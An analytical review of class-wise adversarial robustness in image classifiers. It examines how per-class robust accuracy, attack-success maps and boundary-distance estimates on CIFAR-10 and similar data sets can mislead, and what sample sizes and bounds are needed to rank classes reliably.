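*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reports robust accuracy for each class on six data sets. The gap between the best and worst classes was 6 percentage points on MNIST, up to 40 or 50 on CIFAR-10 and three other data sets, and up to 80 on ImageNet. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results under PGD at a fixed budget, for ordinary adversarial training and three variants.

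| Class | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8% | 67.8% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Automobile | 71.6% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% | 45.1% | 41.0% |
| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 34.5% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% | 37.7% | 47.9% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
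| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Truck | 66.8% | 65.6% | 69.5% | 73.2% |

Tian and colleagues tested these four training methods with five attacks, and automobiles ranked first and cats last in all 20 combinations. The order of the classes in between varied more. For example, birds did better than deer with ordinary adversarial training but worse with TRADES. All the networks had the same architecture, so the agreement is weak evidence about other architectures.

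Part of the low robust accuracy for cats comes from ordinary classification errors. One TRADES network classified 710 of 1,000 cat images correctly before any attack, and 262 of those stayed correct under attack. So 290 of the 738 failures were already misclassified before the attack, and robust accuracy counts them the same way as images very close to the boundary.

The network most often mislabelled the attacked cats as dogs (254), followed by frogs (139), deer (113) and birds (82). The other 150 wrong labels were spread over five classes. In all six data sets, if many images of one class were mislabelled as another, many images of the second class were usually mislabelled as the first. Most confusion was between similar classes, such as two animals, two vehicles, or the digits 6 and 8 in photographs of house numbers, and the network almost never labelled attacked dogs as trucks.

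The choice of attack can change how classes rank in robust accuracy on the same network. PGD follows the cross-entropy gradient, which weights each wrong class by its probability. If these probabilities are nearly equal, the gradient mixes directions towards many classes and may not lead to any of them. To make the probabilities less equal, Tian and colleagues multiplied the logits by a constant before calculating the gradient. On the HE network, a factor of 50 lowered robust accuracy from 47.9% to 23.0% for deer and from 41.0% to 33.3% for birds, which put deer below birds. Robust accuracy for horses fell by only 3.6 points.

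*GF-Score* (2026) cites a finding by Benz and co-workers that robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes. It proposes measuring such gaps with certified scores instead of attacks, but these scores could rank the classes wrongly if the certified bounds are looser for some classes than for others.

### Maps that count successful attacks

The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel of an image to any colour. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for the pixel and colour with differential evolution. The search starts with 400 random candidates, combines them into new ones, and replaces a candidate whenever its successor is better. It needs only the class probabilities, not gradients. They tried all nine other classes as targets for each of 500 altered CIFAR-10 photographs on three CNNs, and counted the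 successes for each pair of source and target classes.

Networks often classified altered images of cats as dogs, but rarely as automobiles. The maps of which classes could be turned into which were nearly symmetric, with a few exceptions. On the Network in Network CNN, ships were easy to turn into other classes, but other classes were hard to turn into ships. On another network, the exception was deer. Since the exceptions differed between networks, the photographs alone can't explain them.

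In *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), the same researchers changed five pixels, favoured small colour changes, and accepted any new label. They expected such an attack to end in the nearest class, so they treated the counts as "an indirect distance map". As before, the attack easily turned cats into dogs on every network, and the maps were roughly symmetric.

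But neither kind of map measures distances. In the one-pixel maps, a barely visible change counts the same as a change from black to white. In the untargeted maps, each image gives at most its nearest class. Suppose that every cat image is 0.20 from the nearest image classified as a dog and 0.21 from the nearest classified as a frog. An attack that always finds the nearest class would change every cat's label to dog, so the map would make frogs look very far away.

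The counts can also be very small. When Su and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack on the original CIFAR-10 photographs, they tried nine targets for each of 300 images, and between 3.6% and 6.0% of the attempts succeeded. That is 96 to 162 successes across 90 pairs, or an average of fewer than two per pair. They report that the attack often caused ships to be classified as airplanes but rarely the reverse. With so few successes, a handful of images could have produced this difference.

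### Why the two directions can differ

A targeted distance runs from an image to a region, so unlike the distance between two images, it need not be the same in both directions. The distances from cats to the "dog" region and from dogs to the "cat" region start from different images and end in different regions.

For example, suppose a network labels a one-pixel image "airplane" if the pixel's value is below 0.45, "ship" from 0.45 to 0.55 and "truck" above 0.55. The airplane images all have a value of 0.10, the ships 0.50 and the trucks 0.90.

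| From | To airplane | To ship | To truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | – | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Ship | 0.05 | – | 0.05 |
| Truck | 0.45 | 0.35 | – |

Ship images are easy to perturb into other classes because the region the network classifies as ship is narrow. Other images are hard to perturb into ships because they are far from that region. Su and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the exceptions in their maps, suggesting that a class should behave this way if its region is long and thin and its images are close to the edge.

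A count of successful attacks can hide this difference. With a budget of 0.40, every ship can become an airplane and vice versa, so the counts are symmetric even though one distance is seven times the other. With a budget of 0.20, only the ships can become airplanes. The near-symmetric maps are therefore compatible with very unequal distances.

The distances between classes also depend on the position of the boundary. In a linear classifier with two classes, raising the bias of the "dog" logit moves the boundary towards the cats. This shortens the distance from every cat to the "dog" region and lengthens the distance from every dog to the "cat" region.

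Researchers who try to make networks fairer to all classes distinguish source-class from target-class unfairness, a distinction that *FERD* (2025) credits to Sun and co-workers. Source-class unfairness means that adversarial examples are easier to make from some classes than from others, and target-class unfairness means that more adversarial examples are misclassified into some classes than into others (*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, 2025). In a source-target matrix, the first corresponds to differences between rows and the second to differences between columns.

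### Predicting which classes attract attacked images

In *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) tried to use the distances between classes to predict which wrong labels attacks produce most often. Their most successful measure links each image to its nearest neighbours and counts the links needed to get from an image of one class to an image of another. They assumed that an attack is more likely to move an image to a nearby class than to a distant one, added up these likelihoods over all source classes, and picked the four most likely targets for the whole network.

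They tested the prediction with the fast gradient sign method and reported accuracies of 99.9% and 94.4% for two CIFAR-10 networks, 64.8% for Fashion-MNIST (64.3% in their conclusion) and 55.3% for MNIST. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over ten classes, any four classes would cover 40% of them, so the MNIST result is only modestly better than chance. Pan and colleagues found that almost every digit in MNIST was a likely target, so a short list would leave out many likely targets.

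The high figures for CIFAR-10 suggest that distances between classes can help identify the columns with the most successes. They don't show that the method can predict which target each source class turns into, because the method gives one list for the whole network. The attack's single step can also pass through the nearest region and end up in another. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the network classified an image of a frog as a deer after a step of 0.1, but as a frog again after a step of 0.2.

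### Similar looks, data or training?

Visual similarity is the most obvious explanation for the patterns. Burkard and Lagesse argue that it should take a smaller change to turn a horse into a camel than into a lizard, because a network that recognises both horses and camels has to give different labels to very similar pictures. The confusion between cats and dogs fits this idea. But similarity is mutual, so it doesn't explain why images would be easy to move out of a class but hard to move into it, or why the exceptions differ between networks.

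The data can create patterns unrelated to the shape of the objects. Tian and colleagues gave the digits in MNIST coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing the same colours, and trained a network on adversarial examples of these pictures. Under attack, the network misclassified digits as others with the same background, even if their shapes were different. The backgrounds had much less influence on how it classified unattacked pictures.

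The same researchers also put white backgrounds behind all 1,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 test set. The number of cats classified correctly under attack rose from 262 to 403, while the number classified correctly without an attack rose only from 710 to 742. Backgrounds clearly affect how often cats are classified correctly under attack. But this doesn't show that backgrounds explain why cats do worse than automobiles, because white backgrounds might help automobiles as well. Class size can't explain the difference, since CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class.

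Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the other classes in the training data. In one test, an attack made a network label 200 cat images as dogs. When Tian and colleagues removed all the dogs from the training data and retrained the network, 119 of these images kept the right label under attack. The other 81 were still mislabeled, so the presence of a dog class only partly explained the original errors.

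Training can change the pattern even if the data and architecture stay the same. TRADES penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and for its attacked version, and the weight of this penalty is normally the same for every class. Tian and colleagues reduced the weight for dogs from 6 to 0.5. The robust accuracy of dogs fell from 43.0% to 34.1%, while that of cats rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, which narrowed the gap from 16.8 points to 0.5. These changes would be expected if the boundary between the two classes had moved away from the cats and towards the dogs.

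Tian and colleagues also report that the accuracy gap between the best and the worst class on CIFAR-10 was five times as large after adversarial training as after standard training. They were probably comparing robust accuracy after adversarial training with ordinary accuracy after standard training, because networks with standard training have hardly any robust accuracy at the usual budgets. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that adversarial training makes the distances more unequal.

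Several newer training methods are designed to reduce the gaps between classes by treating classes differently. DAFA, for example, gives each class its own loss weight and perturbation size during training. According to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, DAFA uses these settings to trade robustness between similar classes, much as the lower weight for dogs shifted robustness from dogs to cats.

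## How do errors on single images carry over to class averages?

Attacks never underestimate a distance, so their errors all have the same sign and don't cancel in a class average. Whether two classes appear in the right order depends on how much the errors differ between them and on which images are chosen. The distances in the examples are invented unless the text names a source.

### When unequal errors reverse the order

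Let μ_A and μ_B be the true average distances of two classes, with μ_A the smaller. If an attack overestimates these averages by the fractions a and b, the measured averages are μ_A · (1 + a) and μ_B · (1 + b). The measured order is the reverse of the true one when

(1 + a) / (1 + b) > μ_B / μ_A.

If a and b are equal, the left side is 1 and the right side is above 1, so equal percentage errors never reverse the order, however large they are.

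Errors on single images can reverse the order of two class averages if they inflate the smaller average by a larger percentage than the larger one. Suppose the true average distances are 0.400 and 0.420, a ratio of 1.05. If these are overestimated by 8% and 2%, the measured averages are 0.432 and 0.428, which are in the wrong order because 1.08/1.02 = 1.059 is greater than 1.05. With overestimates of 8% and 4%, 1.08/1.04 is only 1.038, and the measured averages of 0.432 and 0.437 are in the right order.

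The fraction a is an average of the percentage errors on single images, weighted by each image's distance, so errors on distant images count for more. Suppose a class has two images, with distances of 0.20 and 0.60. Overestimating the smaller distance by 20% raises the class average from 0.40 to 0.42, or by 5%. Overestimating the larger one by 20% instead raises the average to 0.46, or by 15%.

To check the measured order of two classes, one needs only the error of the class that appears farther from the boundary. The true average of the class that appears closer can't be above its measured average, so any error there only widens the true gap. The order is therefore right if the overestimate for the farther class is smaller than the measured gap in per cent. In the example with 0.432 and 0.428, the gap is 0.8%, but the overestimate for the class at 0.432 is 8%. The attack pool in Marro and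 Lombardi's experiment overestimated the average distance by up to 8.8% in a single small network, so gaps of a few per cent are not reliable evidence of the order of classes, even with a good pool.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that errors in lower bounds can also reverse the order of two classifiers. The data set has two classes of equal size. The constant classifier always gives the same label, so it is right on half the images, and noise never changes its answer. The 90% classifier gives the right label for 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The radius that smoothing can guarantee depends on how many noisy copies are tested, because a small sample supports only a cautious estimate. The table gives the average guaranteed radius for noise with a standard deviation of 1, counting misclassified images as zero.

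| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With unlimited copies, the average for the 90% classifier would settle at 1.28 and the other average would grow without limit. The order at 100 copies is therefore wrong, although both averages are more accurate than at 50. If more computation changes the order of two classes, the new order may be wrong.

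### How many images does a class need?

Even exact distances can give the wrong order if the sample is small. If the distances within a class have a standard deviation s, the average over n randomly chosen images has a variance of s²/n. The variances of two independent averages add up, so the difference between two class averages has a standard error of

s · √(2/n).

For s = 0.20 and 100 images per class, the standard error of the difference between the two class averages is 0.028, more than the true gap of 0.020 in the example. If the averages are normally distributed, about one sample in four would put the two classes in the wrong order, even if every distance were exact.

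For the gap to equal k standard errors, each class needs n = 2 · (k · s / gap)² images. With k = 2, a common threshold for treating a difference as more than chance, n is 800. But the measured gap varies around 0.020 from sample to sample, so with 800 images per class it would reach two standard errors only about half the time. Reaching that threshold in 80% of samples takes about 1,600 images per class.

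*SORA* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, notes that the CIFAR-10 test set has exactly 1,000 images per class. CIFAR-10 also has 5,000 training images per class, but the network has learned from those, so their adversarial distances may not be typical of new images.

| Images per class | Standard error of the difference | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.179 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.057 |
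| 800 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.018 |

Paiton and colleagues measured boundary distances for 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, and averaged them over all 100. The sample is much better suited to this overall average than to ranking the classes. With ten images per class and the same spread as above, two class averages would have to differ by 0.18, almost half the average distance, to be two standard errors apart.

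Ranking ten classes means comparing 45 pairs, which makes chance differences more likely. If all ten classes had the same true average, about two of the 45 gaps would still exceed two standard errors. Raising the threshold to about 3.3 standard errors keeps the chance of even one such false difference below 5%. With 1,000 images per class, that threshold corresponds to a gap of 0.029.

Larger samples do not correct the attack's own errors. In the example with overestimates of 8% and 2%, the measured averages would approach 0.432 and 0.428 as the number of images grew, so statistical confidence in the wrong order would increase.

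### Misclassified images

Some images already have the wrong label before any attack, and the order of two classes can depend on how researchers treat them. One option is to count their distance as zero. The class average is then the area under the class's robustness curve. A correctly classified image at distance d adds 1/n to the height of the curve from 0 to d, so it adds d/n to the area. A misclassified image adds nothing. The total is

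area = accuracy × average distance of the correctly classified images.

Suppose the network correctly classifies 95% of the images in class A, at an average distance of 0.40, and 80% of those in class B, at an average distance of 0.45. The areas are 0.38 for A and 0.36 for B, so A has the larger area even though B has the larger average distance. Another option is to measure how far each misclassified image is from the point where the network changes its label. The last row of the table assumes that this distance averages 0.20 in both classes.

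| Misclassified images | Class A | Class B | Class that appears farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.40 | 0.45 | B |
| Counted as zero | 0.38 | 0.36 | A |
| Distance to any change of label | 0.39 | 0.40 | B |

Researchers treat misclassified images in all three ways. Paiton and colleagues chose only images that their networks classified correctly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) counts misclassified images as zeros when averaging guaranteed radii, and notes that the result reflects accuracy as well as robustness. Siedel and colleagues define the distance by a change in the network's own label. However, their early-stopping algorithm, as published, compares the new label with the true one, so on most misclassified images it would stop after one step and return a distance close to zero.

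*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) considers only correctly classified images in its formal criterion for unequal robustness between groups, but calculates its scores from curves that divide by all the images in a group. In the example above, class B would be more robust at some perturbation sizes under the criterion, but less robust by the area under the curve.

Counting misclassified images as zeros can produce absurd results in extreme cases. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" would have an infinite average distance for cats and zero for every other class. Leaving out misclassified images is also flawed, because it removes the most vulnerable ones. Suppose a class has one image at a distance of 0.05 and three at 0.60, for an average of 0.46. If retraining shifts the boundary 0.10 towards all four, the network misclassifies the first image and the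 other three are now at 0.50. The average over correctly classified images rises from 0.46 to 0.50, even though the network has become less robust on every image.

The simplest solution is to report both the accuracy and the average distance of the correctly classified images for each class. Multiplying the two gives the area. Tian and colleagues' TRADES network classified 71% of cats correctly before any attack, so counting the misclassified ones as zero would lower the cats' average distance by 29%.

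### Failed searches

Sometimes an attack finds no label-changing perturbation within its limits. More effort might have produced one beyond the limit, but the true distance may also be well below it, because the attack can miss a close adversarial example. A failed search therefore provides less information than what statisticians call a censored value, which is known only to lie beyond some limit, such as the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a study ends.

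In the following example, an attack with a limit of 1.00 returns distances of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 for class A and fails on a fifth image. For class B, it returns 0.28, 0.36, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.56.

| Value for the failed image | Statistic | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Mean | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Largest distance of any other image | Mean | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| The attack's limit | Mean | 0.48 | 0.40 |
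| Infinity | Median | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Leaving out the images on which the attack fails makes a class look closer to the boundary, and the effect grows with the failure rate. Counting them at the attack's distance limit makes the average depend on a number the researcher chose. It is better to use the distance to the nearest image in the data set that the network labels differently. This distance is usually far too long, but it is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so the class average remains an upper bound too.

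Many researchers use the median to avoid choosing a finite distance for failed searches. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) assigns zero to misclassified images, the length of the perturbation to successful attacks and infinity to failed ones. The median is then finite unless at least half of the searches fail. Brendel and colleagues compared attacks by median distance, but SparseFool and a saliency-map attack did not always find enough adversarial examples for an overall score. *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019), which studies classifiers of network traffic, proposes averaging roughly the distances up to the median as a compromise.

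The median also limits the influence of very distant images, which can dominate an average. Sun and colleagues calculate that, with smoothing, raising the share of correct votes for one image from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the average radius as raising it from 0% to 76% for another.

But replacing a failure with infinity assumes that the image's true distance is in the upper half of its class. If the true distance of the failed image in the example is 0.15, the median of class A is 0.30 instead of 0.40, and class A is closer to the boundary than class B. A finite median can also be far too high. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked a digit network that Madry and co-workers had trained against L-infinity perturbations. The median L2 distance was infinite with a one-step gradient attack and 9.0 with DeepFool,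 but only 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. Unlike the infinite median, the 9.0 gives no sign that the attack failed.

If misclassified images count as having a distance of zero, the median is the perturbation size at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. It therefore also depends on ordinary accuracy, and a class with an accuracy below 50% has a median of zero. The median can also require a larger sample than the mean. For normally distributed distances, its standard error is about 25% larger, so the same precision takes about 1,260 images instead of the 800 calculated earlier.

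### The nearest class differs from image to image

A class profile and a source-target matrix can rank classes differently even if every distance is exact. The average adversarial distance of a class is at most the smallest entry in its row of the matrix because, with dᵢₜ as the distance from image i to target class t,

average over i of (minimum over t of dᵢₜ) ≤ average over i of dᵢₜ, for every t.

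The average adversarial distance equals the smallest entry only if the same target class is nearest, or tied for nearest, for every image.

Suppose one cat image is 0.20 from the region labelled "dog" and 0.40 from "frog", while another is 0.40 from "dog" and 0.20 from "frog". Both matrix entries are 0.30, but the average adversarial distance is 0.20 because each image is 0.20 from its nearest other class. If every truck image is 0.25 from "automobile" and farther from everything else, the smallest matrix entry and the average adversarial distance for trucks are both 0.25. The smallest matrix entries therefore make trucks look closer to the boundary than cats, even though cats have the smaller average adversarial distance.

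Burkard and Lagesse's matrix of digit distances shows only the average for each pair of digits, from which one can't recover a class profile. They could have computed the profile without further attacks by keeping the smallest of the nine targeted distances for each image and averaging the results. In their maps with one image per digit, the smallest entry for each digit is that image's adversarial distance, but one image can't show how often images of the same digit have different nearest classes.

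If an attack does badly on a distant target, that target's matrix entry is too high, but the distance to the nearest class is still right as long as the attack found that one. Sampling error tends to make the smallest entry too low, because the lowest of nine uncertain averages is likely to be one that chance has lowered. If all nine targets had a true average of 0.40 and independent standard errors of 0.02, the smallest estimate would average 0.37. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because targeted distances from the same images are usually correlated.

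### Proving that one class is closer than another

An order is certain for a given set of images if the average upper bound for class A is below the average lower bound for class B:

true average of A ≤ average upper bound of A < average lower bound of B ≤ true average of B.

Showing that class A is closer to the decision boundary on average than class B requires an attack on the images of class A and a verifier for those of class B. For example, if the attack gives an average distance of 0.30 for class A and the verifier gives an average of 0.33 for class B, class A is closer. If the verifier gives only 0.25, we can't tell which class is closer, even if an attack on class B gives an average of 0.45.

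Every image in the comparison needs a bound, and the same rule for misclassified images must apply to both classes. If a verifier runs out of time on some images of class B, one can use the lower bounds it has reached, or zero. For example, if it proves an average lower bound of 0.40 on 90% of the images and nothing on the rest, 0.36 is a valid lower bound on the class average. Published curves of guaranteed accuracy may also provide such bounds. Siedel and colleagues point out that a curve covering enough perturbation sizes shows the distribution of the lower bounds. The area under the curve for one class is therefore that class's average lower bound, with misclassified images counted as zero.

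Two common substitutes for a verifier, CLEVER scores and smoothing radii, don't work here. CLEVER scores can exceed the true distance, so they don't prove a ranking of classes. Smoothing radii apply to the smoothed classifier rather than the original network. For this reason, Nanda and colleagues, who used both attacks and smoothing radii to compare groups of images, warn against giving much weight to comparisons between the two methods.

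Loose bounds make the test hard to pass. Schott and colleagues built a digit classifier from a separate generative model for each digit, which isn't a CNN but allows a fairly tight estimate of a lower bound. The estimated bound averaged 0.69 in L2, while the median attack distance was 2.3. The ratio is about 3.3, though a mean and a median are not strictly comparable. If both classes had this ratio, the test would pass only if class B's attack distance were more than 3.3 times class A's.

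The proof applies only to the images tested. It extends to all pictures of the two classes only if the gap between the average bounds is large compared with its standard error. With averages of 0.30 and 0.33, standard deviations of 0.20 and 100 images per class, the gap is barely more than one standard error, so another sample could easily fail the test. With 1,000 images per class, the same gap would be 3.4 standard errors.

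## Do class patterns hold when the estimator, the network or the norm changes?

If one class is closer to a network's decision boundary than another, different methods of estimating the distances should rank the two classes the same way. If that ranking comes from the images, it should also appear in other networks trained on them. Nanda and colleagues tested both predictions by comparing two attacks and smoothing on five data sets. The two attacks nearly always agreed on whether a group of images was closer to the boundary than the rest, but they agreed with smoothing much less often.

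### Robustness bias

Nanda and colleagues say a classifier has robustness bias when one group of images lies significantly closer to the decision boundary, or significantly farther from it, than the other images. The group can be a class, or images of people who share an attribute such as gender. Their toy example shows that two classifiers can differ in robustness bias even if both label every point correctly. With the first classifier, perturbations up to a fixed size can change the label of 70% of the points in one subgroup and 30% in the other, while with the second they can change 30% in both.

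Their score for a group P compares areas under robustness curves:

σ(P) = (area for P − area for the other images) / area for the other images.

A score of −0.2 means the group's area is 20% smaller than that of the others. The published formula adds up the other groups' curves, but the researchers presumably averaged them, because a figure caption describes the same sum as a mean. Summing would give nearly every class a negative score. Ten identical classes, for example, would each score 1/9 − 1, or −0.89.

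Since σ is a ratio, the units cancel. This helps when comparing data sets, because the median distance for a linear classifier ranged from 0.06 on one data set to 0.40 on another. But the area equals accuracy times the average distance of the correctly classified images, so σ also depends on accuracy. If a network classifies 60% of one class correctly and 75% of the other images, the correctly classified images of that class must be 25% farther from the boundary on average for σ to be zero.

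The data sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes, CIFAR-100 with the same pictures sorted into 20 superclasses, and two collections of faces, Adience and UTKFace. The networks classified the faces by age, into eight groups for Adience and five for UTKFace. Nanda and colleagues also divided the faces in both collections by gender, and the UTKFace faces by race. Of the resulting 151 groups, 100 are CIFAR-100 classes, so any total over all the groups mostly describes that data set.

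### How often the estimates agree

Nanda and colleagues estimated distances with DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and randomised smoothing. They also calculated exact distances for multinomial logistic regression, a linear classifier to which the distance formula applies. They then counted how often two methods gave σ the same sign.

If the methods were unrelated and each gave a positive σ for half the groups, they would agree on 50% of the groups by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. The last column of the table assumes a chance agreement of 50%.

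| Comparison | Same sign | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack with the direct calculation | 125 of 151 | 83% | 0.66 |
| Smoothing with the direct calculation | 101 of 151 | 67% | 0.34 |
| DeepFool with Carlini–Wagner, five CNNs | 708 of 755 | 94% | 0.88 |

If one sign is more common than the other, chance agreement is higher. For example, if 30% of the groups are positive under each method, unrelated methods would agree on 58% of the groups (0.3² + 0.7²), and kappa for smoothing would fall to 0.21.

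Nanda and colleagues take the 83% as evidence that attacks can identify robustness bias, but they don't name the classifier they attacked for this comparison. If it was the logistic regression, the agreement is surprisingly low. In a linear classifier, DeepFool reaches the nearest boundary in one step, and its final multiplication by 1.02 cancels out in σ. DeepFool should therefore give almost exactly the same scores as the formula, but 26 signs differed. A software problem could explain this.

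If the attacks were run on a CNN, the direct calculation doesn't give that network's true distances, because it measures distances in a different classifier. The 83% would then be evidence that a linear classifier and a CNN have similar class patterns, but it wouldn't show that the attacks are accurate. Either way, the comparison provides no true distances for any CNN.

The 94% agreement between the attacks is also weaker evidence than it appears. Both attacks follow gradients from the original image, so they may overestimate the same classes. The counts suggest that they often differ from the direct calculation on the same groups. If the attacks disagreed on about nine of the 151 groups (6%), then Carlini–Wagner would also differ from the direct calculation on about 21 of the 26 groups where DeepFool does.

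The network's accuracy also adds to the agreement. Both attacks start from the same correctly classified images, so a class with low accuracy has a smaller area with both attacks. One network classified only 40% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, so its accuracy could differ widely between classes. Those differences alone could make two poor attacks agree on many signs.

### Attacks against smoothing

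Smoothing doesn't follow gradients to a boundary point, so it is less likely to share the attacks' errors. Its agreement with them varied by data set, as Nanda and colleagues report:

| Data set | Smoothing and DeepFool | Smoothing and Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Adience | 83% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 77% |
| UTKFace | 74% | 73% |
| CIFAR-100, superclasses | 66% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100, classes | 54% | 54% |

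(Their text describes the agreement on UTKFace as 75% or more, slightly above the figures in their own table.)

On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the agreement is close to chance. The percentages are consistent with six networks per data set, which would give 600 comparisons. The signs would then match in 323 or 324 of them, compared with about 300 expected for unrelated methods. Pooled over all five data sets, the agreement is about 60%, far below the 94% between the attacks.

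The smoothed classifier could have different class patterns from the original network even if every estimate were exact, so this result doesn't show that the attacks are wrong. Many CIFAR-100 classes may also be close to the average, where a small error can change the sign. If that is the main cause, agreement should be much higher for classes far from the average, which one could check by leaving out all groups with σ close to zero.

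### A sign is not a rank

Agreement on the sign of every class does not determine most of the ranking. In the following example, which uses invented areas, two estimators agree on every sign but reverse the order within each pair of neighbouring classes.

| Class | Area, estimator A | σ | Area, estimator B | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.20 | −40% | 0.25 | −21% |
| Deer | 0.24 | −25% | 0.19 | −44% |
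| Ship | 0.36 | +29% | 0.41 | +56% |
| Truck | 0.40 | +50% | 0.35 | +24% |

With estimator A, cats are closest to the boundary and trucks are farthest, while with estimator B, deer are closest and ships are farthest. If five of the ten classes are below the average distance and five are above, 14,400 different orders are consistent with that split.

The size of σ was less consistent than its sign. The σ from the direct calculation differed by an average of 0.17 from DeepFool's and 0.19 from Carlini–Wagner's. The variances of these differences were 0.07 and 0.06, so their standard deviations were about 0.25. If one method places a class 10% farther from the boundary than the rest, another could easily place it 30% farther.

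### Different networks and stages of training

The five CNNs were AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and SqueezeNet, with accuracies from 77% to 92% on CIFAR-10. Nanda and colleagues found that the signs were largely the same in all five, but that a bias can appear in some networks and not others.

They single out the division of UTKFace by race, which had comparatively low scores in every network. The low scores can't apply to every racial group, because σ compares each group with the others and some group must be at or above the average. In the direct calculation, UTKFace showed a bias for the group labelled "Black" but not for the one labelled "Female", so whether a data set appears biased depends on how one divides it. Adience showed hardly any bias by gender.

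After one pass through the training data, 82% to 84% of the 755 signs, depending on the attack, already matched those of the fully trained network. Halfway through training, 88% to 89% matched. Nanda and colleagues were surprised that so many matched after one pass. But all five CNNs had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they did not start from random weights. This shared pretraining may also have made the networks more alike than if they had been trained from scratch.

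Between the halfway point and the end of training, 84 signs changed with DeepFool and 90 with Carlini–Wagner. Switching between the two attacks changed 47. In this experiment, the class pattern therefore depended more on the stage of training than on which of the two attacks was used.

Nanda and colleagues changed the class pattern deliberately by training networks with a penalty for unequal robustness between a group and the remaining images. In a CIFAR-10 network without the penalty, trucks tended to be farther from the boundary than other classes. The penalty reduced this difference, and accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.8%. On UTKFace it also reduced a difference between racial groups, but accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. So a class pattern can change while the data stay the same and accuracy barely changes. The penalty relies on the one-step linear estimate of each distance, so training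 may have partly equalised the estimates rather than the distances.

### When a stronger attack makes networks agree

In the CIFAR-10 results of Tian and colleagues, cats ranked last in all 20 combinations of training method and attack, but the class just above them varied. It was birds in nine combinations, deer in five and dogs in five, and deer and dogs tied in the remaining one.

The training method seemed to explain much of this variation. Birds ranked second to last under all five attacks with the HE method and under four of them with TRADES, but never with ordinary adversarial training or MART. These results might suggest that HE and TRADES make birds more vulnerable than deer, while the other two methods make deer more vulnerable than birds.

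But the pattern changed when Tian and colleagues used their stronger version of PGD, which multiplies the logits by a constant. The table shows the robust accuracy for birds and deer with the constant that worked best on each network.

| Training | Birds, PGD | Deer, PGD | Birds, stronger attack | Deer, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 39.1% | 36.7% | 38.8% | 33.9% |
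| TRADES | 37.8% | 40.6% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| MART | 45.1% | 37.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| HE | 41.0% | 47.9% | 33.3% | 23.0% |

With the stronger attack, deer have smaller adversarial distances than birds in all four networks, and only cats have smaller distances than deer. The apparent difference between training methods was at least partly a measurement error. All five original attacks had ranked birds below deer on the HE network, so agreement among the attacks did not prevent the error.

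The new order is also uncertain. With 1,000 test images per class and a robust accuracy near 40%, the difference between two classes has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and birds and deer differ by only 1.1 points on the TRADES network. An even stronger attack might also lower robust accuracy more for birds than for deer.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) also identifies cats and deer as the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 classes, in ResNet-18 networks attacked with 100 steps of PGD. Tian and colleagues used a wide residual network, so this is some evidence that the same two classes are weakest in different CNNs. The paper's proposed training method, which adjusts the weight of each class, raised the robust accuracy of cats and deer considerably and slightly lowered that of some stronger classes. It also gave the smallest variance between classes under all three attacks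 tested. The vulnerability of cats and deer is therefore common, but it depends on how the network is trained.

### Certified scores in 17 networks

The certified scores in *GF-Score* don't depend on attacks, since they are calibrated using only accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, cats were the most vulnerable class in 13 of 17 networks, and automobiles were the most robust in ten. If every class were equally likely to be the most vulnerable, the expected number for cats would be about two networks.

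The paper attributes this consistency to the pictures, such as the similarity between cats and dogs, rather than to training. But another class was the most vulnerable in four networks, and automobiles were not the most robust in seven. Either the networks really differ or the certified scores have errors that vary by class, and we can't tell which from the counts.

Networks with higher overall robustness also had larger gaps between classes, though their class patterns may still be the same. If training doubles every distance, class averages of 0.10 and 0.15 become 0.20 and 0.30, so the gap doubles while the ratio stays the same. Anyone comparing gaps across networks should therefore report ratios as well as differences.

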